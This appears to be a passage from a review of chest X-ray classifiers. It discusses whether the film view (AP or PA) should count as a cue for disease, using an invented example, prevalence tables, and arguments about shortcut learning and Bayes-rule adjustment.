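With the tools, the model detected 96% of enlarged hearts at a specificity of 93%. When it assessed the film visually, with the heart and lungs outlined, it detected 87% at a specificity of 21%. It also reached 100% sensitivity and specificity for some conditions of the aorta, which suggests that the reference labels may come from similar measurements. If so, the results measure how well the system applies a rule more than how well it finds disease.

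Mistakes about the view were the main source of error in assessing heart size. Specificity rose substantially when Ranjit and colleagues gave the model the true view instead of having it infer the view. If the file does not record the view, a program can estimate it from the anatomy. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) describes a system that does this by calculating how much of each shoulder blade overlaps the lung.

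A classifier with no information about view could not make this correction. It would have to apply one standard to every heart shadow, so it would either wrongly report enlarged hearts on AP films or miss real enlargement on PA films.

### Whether the view should count

Radiologists routinely correct measurements for the view, and this is uncontroversial. People disagree about whether a classifier should raise its score because bedside patients are more likely to be ill.

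The argument for using the view is that patients on AP films are often sicker. Xing and colleagues, who tried generated films as a remedy, draw an arrow from effusion to view in one of their causal models because patients with more severe effusions are less mobile. A classifier that ignores the view loses this information. The invented collection from earlier, with 200 diseased patients on AP films and 50 on PA films, shows how much the information can help. The table compares the classifier that adds a bonus to AP scores with one that ignores the view and has a threshold chosen to give about as many false alarms at the first hospital.

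| Hospital and classifier | Missed on AP films | Missed on PA films | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, uses view | 34 | 25 | 563 |
| First hospital, ignores view | 62 | 16 | 565 |
| Prevalences swapped, uses view | 9 | 100 | 612 |
| Prevalences swapped, ignores view | 16 | 62 | 565 |

At the first hospital, the classifier that uses the view misses 59 patients instead of 78, but among patients filmed standing it misses half of those with the disease instead of about a third. At the hospital with the opposite prevalences, it misses 109 patients instead of 78 and raises more false alarms. NIH and CheXpert also have opposite prevalence patterns for pneumonia, though the difference is much smaller.

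The example also helps to settle whether making a classifier fairer between views lowers its accuracy. Pereira and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two, while Sutariya and Petersen deny that one is inherent. Removing useful view information must reduce accuracy on films where view and disease are linked as they were in the training films. On other films, removing it may leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it, as apparently happened on MIMIC-CXR.

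Another objection is that the doctor already knows the patient is in bed and may count this twice. In the invented collection, suppose the classifier correctly reports a 50% probability of disease for an AP film with the hazy patch and 17% for a PA film with it. A doctor who took these figures as evidence from the lungs alone would adjust for the view again and arrive at 64% and 7%. A similar mistake hardly lowered the AUC in Badgeley and colleagues' simulation with hip films. But the AUC does not reflect how wrong probabilities would mislead a doctor who decides on treatment at a certain level of risk.

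Zech and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a classifier that treats portable films as a sign of pneumonia might work at many hospitals and still be of little clinical use. They compare it to a classifier that recognises a pneumothorax by the drain that treats it, which could fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has inserted a drain. Likewise, if a doctor orders a portable film to find out whether a feverish patient has pneumonia, a score that is high because the film is portable gives the doctor no new information.

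This objection is weaker for software that only sorts a radiologist's worklist, because the aim is to put the most likely cases first and no doctor has yet weighed the patient's condition. Whether a cue is acceptable therefore depends on the task as well as the statistics. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, leave such judgments to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists. Their method produces pictures that exaggerate one cue at a time, and the panel discusses what each cue might reflect. For chest films, underexposure was one of the cues that made a classifier more likely to report an abnormality. Like the view, it comes from how the film was taken.

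Even a classifier used to order a worklist does not need to learn from the image to score portable films higher. The file usually records the view, so a hospital could multiply the likelihood ratio from a classifier trained to ignore view by the odds of disease among its own AP or PA patients, following Bayes' rule. Staff could then see how much the view contributed, leave out that contribution when a doctor will read the score, and update it if the mix of patients changed. The hospital would need its own count of disease by view, based on a reference standard that is reliable for bedside films.
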